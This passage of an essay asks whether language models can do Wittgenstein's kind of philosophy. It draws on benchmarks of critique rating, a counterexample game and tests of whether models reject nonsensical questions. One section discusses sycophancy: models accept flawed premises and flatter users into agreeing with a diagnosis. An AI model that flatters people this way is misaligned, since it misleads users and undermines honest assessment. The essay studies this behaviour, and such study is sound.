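Their best guess is that companies train models to think mainly by using mathematics and programming problems, and that the skill does not carry over to subjects where answers are harder to check. If they are right, the result is what Dai would expect, and it counts against the first step from science to philosophy.

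But the same results also support the opposite view. GPT-5 and two of OpenAI's other reasoning models, o3-pro and o3, took three of the top four places, and all three were trained heavily on problems whose answers can be checked. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length, had an error of 0.127. The comparison with thinking switched off cannot separate the two explanations, because a model such as Claude Opus 4.1 keeps what it learned in training even when it answers immediately.

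Four of the ten pairs are more informative because each compares a version trained to think with one that was not. In three of these pairs the difference was less than 0.01, and in the fourth the thinking version did better by 0.015. This gives some support to the researchers' guess, but all of these models are small or mid-sized. Models may also fail to use their thinking well. Cooper and colleagues found that models often reached a wrong verdict with little real thought, and that examples of careful reasoning could make them more thorough.

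Several human raters rated a subset of 52 criticisms separately, then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours. Only three large disagreements remained. The raters came to agree on how strong one criticism was despite holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. This suggests that Hacker's history of disagreement gives too pessimistic a picture, since philosophers who cannot agree on an answer may still agree on which arguments are good. But the raters were a small group with similar interests, and the researchers acknowledge that others might have agreed less.

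Most of the persistent disagreements were about how to interpret a position or a criticism. Raters had to work out what someone meant before they could judge whether that person was right, which is where Wittgenstein thought philosophical work should begin. The models still did worse than the experts. On a broader measure that included the separate qualities, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.139 on the 209 criticisms they both rated, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208.

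Those results are for models from 2025, and researchers have since built ways to follow newer ones. Redwood Research created a larger dataset of the same kind, with 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, charts how closely models' ratings match those of the experts. Anthropic describes a Conceptual Reasoning Index, a combined score that includes 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and many are about choices that depend on accurate predictions of the chooser's own behaviour.

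Anthropic's decision-theory questions have correct answers, and a further 130 questions are about a model's attitudes. Separating the two is sensible, but it means that even here researchers measure ability most easily where philosophy is most like mathematics. A model can correctly work out what each theory of rational choice recommends without determining which theory we should accept, or whether "rational" has a settled use in such strange situations.

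The most direct test so far is a competition for essays written mostly by AI systems. According to the *AI Philosophy Competition* announcement, entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical subject by 31 October 2026, each with a report on how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Herman Cappelen, and will announce the results at the end of January 2027. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) notes that the panel leans towards technical areas of philosophy, where we might expect language models to do better. If an essay impresses these judges, nobody will need to infer from AI systems' success with theorems that they can do philosophy of that kind. A Wittgensteinian would still want to know whether any essay examined a question and found that it needed no answer.

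## Could a language model do philosophy of this kind?

A commenter on LessWrong argues that language models may be better suited to philosophy if its task is to clarify language than if its task is to build theories. The commenter says that Williamson and Dai both think of philosophy as building general theories, but that if Wittgenstein is right instead, AI may soon be about as good at philosophy as the best humans. Models are already good at criticising and clarifying people's writing, and they get better at it as companies train larger ones, which companies have strong reasons to want. The commenter does not expect such systems to solve grand philosophical problems, but thinks they could make individual people wiser by clearing up their confusions.

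Wittgenstein's own remarks give the argument some support. In section 340 of the *Philosophical Investigations* he says that we can't guess how a word functions, and have to look at its use and learn from that. Language models learn mostly from examples of use. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that developers first train a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a collection of texts that often runs to trillions of words. No philosopher has seen as many uses of "time" or "know". But Wittgenstein adds that the difficulty is to remove the prejudice that stops us from looking at the use, and that it is "not a stupid prejudice". The training texts contain this prejudice too, since they include Augustine's puzzle about time and many books that treat it as a deep discovery.

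### Editing and clarifying

The argument's weak point is its assumption that editing prose and removing a conceptual confusion take the same skill. Suppose a student writes, "Owing to the fact that the past has ceased to be in existence, it is not within our power to carry out a measurement of it." A good editor would change this to "We cannot measure the past, because it no longer exists." The new sentence is much clearer, but it keeps Augustine's confusion and makes it more persuasive.

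An editor usually helps a writer say what he already means. In section 334, Wittgenstein discusses the phrase "So you really wanted to say ...", which suggests that the right words express something the person had in mind all along. He thinks we use the phrase to lead someone from one form of expression to another, and he compares this with the problem of trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. People looked for a method for some two thousand years, until a nineteenth-century mathematician proved that there isn't one. Someone who understands the proof no longer wants such a method. In the same way, Augustine would have to give up "We cannot measure the past", not just reword it.

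The two skills overlap. An editor who notices that "stress" has changed its meaning halfway through a paragraph has done part of a Wittgensteinian's work. But a Wittgensteinian may also ask an author to withdraw a sentence that is grammatical, clear and widely believed, and an editor can do her job well for years without ever doing that.

Wittgenstein's friend Rush Rhees thought it was a mistake to describe philosophy as clarifying the misuse of words. Beran (2026) reports in *Alone Together* that Rhees thought someone puzzled about time should not look the word up in a dictionary. For Rhees, philosophical difficulties come from confusion about "what using words is", and "What is time?" is a question about the role of time in the lives of people who talk about it. Hacker would probably reply that a proper description of how we use "time" already includes clocks, appointments and waiting.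 On either view, supplying definitions would not help. A model would have to describe what people do, though it could learn a lot about that from novels, diaries and instruction manuals.

Models might also help to make surveyable representations. Noichl's prize-winning 2024 essay, *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, describes a first attempt at something similar. Noichl used language models to extract 6,059 philosophical positions from 1,025 articles about AI, and to record whether each author was for or against them. He then drew a map that put articles close together if they dealt with similar subjects and took similar positions. The map grouped the articles sensibly, with those about the mind in one area, those about the moral status of AI in another, and supporters and opponents of particular arguments in separate clusters. He doubted that the models of the time could produce interesting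 philosophy, but thought they could help philosophers find their way around.

That sounds like Wittgenstein, who said that someone with a philosophical problem does not know his way about. But Noichl's map shows what philosophers have claimed, whereas a Wittgensteinian wants an overview of how people use the words. Someone could learn from such a map which theories of time compete and still be as puzzled about time as Augustine was. The same technique would be more useful if researchers applied it to ordinary speech. Five people had to read a hundred uses of "voluntary" to show that Ryle was wrong about the word. A model could sort a hundred thousand and pick out kinds of example that a philosopher had not thought of.

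### Does the model have to be one of us?

A philosopher who reminds Augustine how "we" measure time is describing a practice of his own community. Cavell argues that such a philosopher needs no survey of usage, but his argument applies only to native speakers. A language model learned English from other people's texts, so it may be more like a foreign linguist.

Wittgenstein considered whether machines could think. Section 281 of the *Investigations*, from which Bennett and Hacker take their principle about brains, covers living human beings and whatever resembles them. In section 359 he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and whether we should call the human body such a machine. He says the body surely comes as close as possible to being one. In the next section someone objects that a machine surely can't think, and Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement. He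 says we apply the word "think" to human beings and to things that resemble them, but also to dolls and perhaps to ghosts.

Wittgenstein held that a thing must be enough like a human being for us to have a use for the word "think" in describing it. He did not say that it must be alive, and he did not rule out thinking machines. Language models can talk, and in that respect they are more like us than any machine he could have seen. In most other respects they are hardly like us at all. For example, they have no body with which to show pain, as we do when we hold an aching jaw.

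In section 344 Wittgenstein says that we do not say of a parrot or a gramophone that it talks to itself, because we say this only of someone who can speak in the ordinary sense. The gramophone is a poor comparison for a language model. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that is not in their training data. A model can also give another example when asked, or reply to an objection, which neither a parrot nor a gramophone can do.

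The method may require only mastery of words, not thought or feeling. In section 315 Wittgenstein asks whether someone who had never felt pain could understand the word "pain", and how we could decide. Hacker's usual test of understanding is whether someone uses a word correctly and can explain what it means. If that is enough, a model could understand "pain" without ever having felt pain.

Wittgensteinian philosophers disagree about this. Beran, who teaches in the Czech Republic, summarises several of their views:

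- Gubelmann thinks that language models do not yet understand language, but that nothing prevents them in principle from mastering it, because mastery consists in use.
- Ground suggests that we may need to distinguish "use" from "usage". The usage of "Pass the butter, please" is a pattern in texts. Its use includes wanting butter and getting it.
- Williams thinks that treating a chatbot as a person is parasitic on the way we treat each other.
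- Pelland and colleagues argue that a model's errors are "ruleless". A child who adds wrongly may be following a rule of his own, and a teacher can find out what it is. They think that without a background shared with us, a model's errors cannot make sense in this way.

Pelland and colleagues' argument is the most useful, because we can compare it with the mistakes models make. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave a small model, Gemma 3 4B, 85 statements to classify as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (raising a real conceptual question without containing a contradiction). The model classified 47 correctly. It called 58 of the statements paradoxes, although only 32 were, and it gave this label to half of the plain contradictions. If a pupil made the same mistakes, a teacher would say that the pupil used "paradox" for anything puzzling, and would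 know how to correct this. The pattern makes it doubtful that models' errors are always ruleless, although it doesn't show that the model was following a rule.

Ground's distinction is harder to deal with. Millière and Buckner's survey covers a similar dispute in the wider literature. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, because it never connects them with things. It is like trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply with Kripke's account of names, on which I can talk about Aristotle without knowing much about him because my use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who knew him. If a model counts as part of our linguistic community, its words could refer to things in the same way. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill think that meaning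 comes mainly from a concept's connections with other concepts. They point out that we understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine exists.

Mandelkern and Linzen's reply does not settle whether a model can do philosophy of Wittgenstein's kind, because the model's word "water" might refer to water even if the model had not learned when we would refuse to call something water. The connections that Piantadosi and Hill describe are closer to what Wittgenstein called grammar, so the question is whether models have learned them.

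There is good evidence that models have learned some conceptual distinctions. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) compared impossible events, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, with nonsensical ones, such as "baking a cake inside a sigh". They wrote 70 sets of such phrases and asked 149 people to sort them into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense, which people did very consistently. But when asked how likely the events were, people rated both the impossible and the nonsensical ones close to zero, and the ratings did not distinguish them. Wittgenstein would expect this, since something nonsensical isn't just extremely unlikely.

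Hu and colleagues then looked at the probabilities that five language models assigned to the phrases as pieces of text. These probabilities did separate the impossible from the nonsensical, while those from a simpler statistical program did not. So models can learn something about the limits of sense from text alone. The researchers leave open whether people treat nonsense as different from impossibility in kind or only in degree. A Wittgensteinian would insist on a difference in kind, and might say that the models' probabilities track the boundary without being a rule for drawing it. But the same could be true of many speakers, who follow the rule for "nearly" and "almost" without being able to state it.

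### Can the reader check for himself?

It may not matter whether a model is a competent speaker, because the person it is talking to is one. If a model reminds Augustine that people read a clock at the beginning and end of an examination, he does not need to trust it, because he can see for himself that people do this. A foreigner or a child could give him the same reminder, just as a chess player can recognise a rule that a computer prints on a screen.

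This is a good answer for most of Wittgenstein's examples, but it works less well where competent speakers hesitate. Hacker says that a mental image cannot be a sample, and Marconi disagrees with him about "understand". In such cases a human philosopher can say "I wouldn't put it like that", which is one piece of evidence about how English speakers talk. If a model produces the same sentence, we have to ask whether it reflects the habits of millions of speakers, which would be better evidence than one philosopher's judgement, or repeats what philosophers have written about the example.

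The reader also cannot check what the model leaves out. Ryle's examples of "voluntary" were all correct, but he went wrong because they were all about accusations and excuses. A reader could agree with every reminder a model gave him and still accept a false picture of the word, especially if the model chose its examples to support what he already thought.

### The Counterexample Game

Several researchers have tested how well models judge what we would say in a particular case. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had models play a game that graduate students in philosophy sometimes play to pass the time. One person defines a concept, another finds a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of twenty concepts, including friend, weed, sandwich, lying and forgiving. Models then took over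 both parts:

1. A model reads the definition and describes a realistic case that it misclassifies.
2. Another model, or another copy of the same one, revises the definition to deal with the case. It has instructions not to trivialise the definition or merely list exceptions.
3. The process repeats with the new definition.

For example, a game was defined as an activity that people do for fun. A model gave the counterexample of a professional poker player, who may be miserable and still be playing a game. All the human judges accepted this. A neighbour was defined as someone who lives close by, and the model's counterexample was a farming family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. The judges rejected this one. In the countryside, two miles can be close.

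Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy judged sixty counterexamples from games that Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, had played against itself. On average they accepted 32% of the counterexamples, whereas Opus accepted 60% as a judge. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between Opus and an individual judge, Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. But the people also often disagreed with each other. Any two of them gave the same verdict on between 57% and 78% of the cases, and the majority agreed with Opus on 68%.

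In a longer experiment, models from three companies took turns at random for fifty rounds. Opus rated the results:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Counterexamples that Opus accepted | 48% | 9% |

The rated accuracy of the definitions rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off. After that, the models mostly added special cases, often in response to bad counterexamples. Seeing the earlier rounds made no difference.

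The models seem to have done badly at a task that the later Wittgenstein had given up. He thought that a concept such as "game" is held together by family resemblance, so anyone who insists on a definition can expect to end up with a long list. Drucker and Mahowald mention this view and say that they disagree with each other about how far the search for definitions can succeed. Their models had no chance to reply that examples would explain the word better. We also don't know how people would have done, since nobody asked human philosophers to play fifty rounds. Drucker and Mahowald acknowledge this, and add that human philosophers have improved their analyses over much longer periods.

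The judging matters more for Wittgenstein's method than the definitions do, because a philosopher who gives reminders also has to describe a case and say what we would call it. Opus seems to have been too lenient a judge. It also gave a different kind of reason when judging a counterexample about children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said that this isn't a game, but Opus said that it is, appealing to developmental psychologists and game theorists as well as to ordinary usage. Experts have no special authority over the ordinary use of "game". Still, Opus may have been right about the word, since parents do talk about children's "game of pirates", and the fifth judge thought its answer plausible.

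### Questions that make no sense

A Wittgensteinian also has to notice when a question makes no sense, and several groups of researchers have tested whether models do so. *BSBench* (2025) contains forty impossible questions, and its full title refers to finding the largest prime number, which does not exist. The models tested were far from perfect at saying that they could not answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses plausible names for nonexistent concepts, derived from real ones. All six models in the main test struggled to hold back from explaining these concepts. Pointing out that such a name has no meaning is close to the strict method that Wittgenstein described at the end of the *Tractatus*.

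Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that training models to reason often made them worse at declining to answer unclear, ill-posed or unanswerable questions. In *PhantomBench*, larger models and reasoning models were often less likely to abstain than smaller general-purpose ones.

The largest differences between models come from a test by Peter Gostev, who listed rejecting invalid premises among the things models still do badly. His *BullshitBench* (2026) has a hundred questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real technical terms and look legitimate but make no sense. Some apply a mechanism where it does not belong, as if someone asked how far to lower a contract's viscosity before both sides sign it. Three other models judge whether each answer clearly rejects the question, objects but goes along with it, or accepts it.

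Arena, a company that compares AI models, reported results for 88 model versions available in early 2026. The share of questions they clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. The highest score outside Anthropic was 78%, for Qwen 3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The best models from OpenAI and Google scored 48%. In several families of models, the versions that reasoned before answering did worse than the versions that didn't. Arena suggests that companies train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so a model that thinks for longer puts more effort into constructing an answer. This fits the Wittgensteinian worry that training on problems with known answers creates a habit of answering.

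The same results show that developers can change the habit. Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, rejected 43% of the questions, less than half the share that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the following year. Reasoning does not always make things worse. Noichl complained in a 2024 essay that models could not reliably tell him which European countries begin with Q. When he asked o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to check a draft for typing errors, it pointed out that the example was misleading because there are no such countries.

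Gostev's scores have two weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the winner and one of the three judges, although the judges agreed with each other about 80% of the time. More seriously, all hundred questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get full marks. Lee's small model recognised that something was wrong with 93% of the defective or puzzling statements, but it also found fault with ten of the seventeen ordinary ones. Hacker's opponents think that he, too, calls perfectly good neuroscience nonsense, and a model that agreed with him too readily would do the same.

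Philosophical nonsense is also much harder to spot than a contract's viscosity. In section 348 Wittgenstein describes a sentence that seems quite in order until we want to do something with it, and two sections later he gives an example. Knowing what "It is five o'clock here" means does not tell us what "It is five o'clock on the sun" means, though it may seem to. If we explain the second sentence by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock, we assume that we already know when to call a time on the sun the same as a time here, which we have not settled.

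If someone asked a model what time it is on the sun when it is five o'clock in London, the model might subtract the eight minutes or so that light takes to reach us. The physics would be correct, but the model would have accepted the question as it stands. A better answer would be that our hours come from the sun's position in our sky, that the sun has no position in its own sky, and that astronomers who need to date events there have adopted a rule for doing so. Today's best models may well give the better answer, but they were also trained on Wittgenstein's writing. So a model's success with his examples, or with Augustine's, is weak evidence that it could find a confusion nobody has yet described.

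### Acknowledgement and flattery

If a model does offer a diagnosis, on Wittgenstein's view it is correct only if the person diagnosed accepts it. In the *Big Typescript*, a long work he assembled in 1933, he says we can convict someone of a mistake only if he acknowledges that we have found the right expression for what he felt. He compares this with psychoanalysis. A philosopher should describe the misleading thought so exactly that the other person says yes, that is just how he meant it.

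This is reasonable because the diagnosis is about what misled a particular person. Two people may both say that we cannot measure the past, one because he thinks of time as a length and the other because he worries about whether the past is real. An observer can't always tell who has which picture, but each can recognise his own.

It becomes a problem if the model is good at getting people to agree. After the first stage of training, developers usually adjust a model to produce the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. The developers want honest answers, but people also like hearing that they are right. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) mentions several studies in which models went along with a flawed premise in a question, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

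Sycophancy can spoil a diagnosis in two ways. A man might think he has lost his memories of a holiday because his brain has deleted the file. A model might tell him that this is a helpful way to think about it, and so leave him confused. Or it might tell him that he has seen through a picture that fools most neuroscientists. He would be pleased to acknowledge this diagnosis, whether or not the picture had ever misled him. Wittgenstein said in lectures in 1938 that some of Freud's explanations appeal to people because of their charm, so he knew that a patient may agree for bad reasons.

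He also describes what is missing in such cases. In section 323 of the *Investigations* he imagines someone on whom light always seems to be dawning, who exclaims "Now I have it!" but can never justify himself in practice. Wittgenstein is discussing a pupil who has to continue a series of numbers, but the point also applies to philosophy. If Augustine agrees that he was treating an hour as a length, and the next day wonders how anyone can measure a song when its first notes have already gone, he did not understand what he agreed to. Acknowledgement is worth more if the person can then deal with a new case that nobody has explained to him.

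Beran met a subtler difficulty when he asked ChatGPT for songs with a quality he calls "melancholic euphoria". Its answers mostly combined the meanings of the two words, as a dictionary entry might. He could not explain the quality much better himself, and began to suspect that he was like Wittgenstein's diarist, for whom whatever seems right is right. He would have been just as vague with a friend, but the friend would have teased him, pressed him, or played him something unexpected, and in time they might have found out what they were talking about. He could have told ChatGPT to press him, but he thinks this would not have been the same. Beran attributes the difference to the trust between people, and does not predict what future chatbots will be able to do.

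His experience with music may not carry over to philosophy, where ordinary words such as "time" and "know" cause the trouble, and the quality of an objection doesn't depend on who makes it. But professional philosophers said similar things about earlier models. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 philosophers in the United States, some of whom tried GPT-4 during the interview. None thought that models could reliably help with the difficult parts of their work. One called the models "cowardly", and others found them bland. They wanted a conversation partner who would listen charitably and also push back. The best models in Gostev's test now push back against technical nonsense most of the time, a considerable change in two years, but it is harder to challenge a user's own cherished picture than a stranger's odd question about finance.

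How much flattery matters depends on which reading of Wittgenstein we accept. On the therapeutic reading, only the effect on the confused person counts, so a model that wins his agreement too easily has undermined the only test. Hacker's elucidatory reading has another test, because any competent speaker, including one the model was not trying to please, can check its description of how we use a word. Other speakers could read the man's conversation about his lost holiday and see whether what the model told him about "remember" was true, but only he could say whether he had been thinking of his memory as a file.
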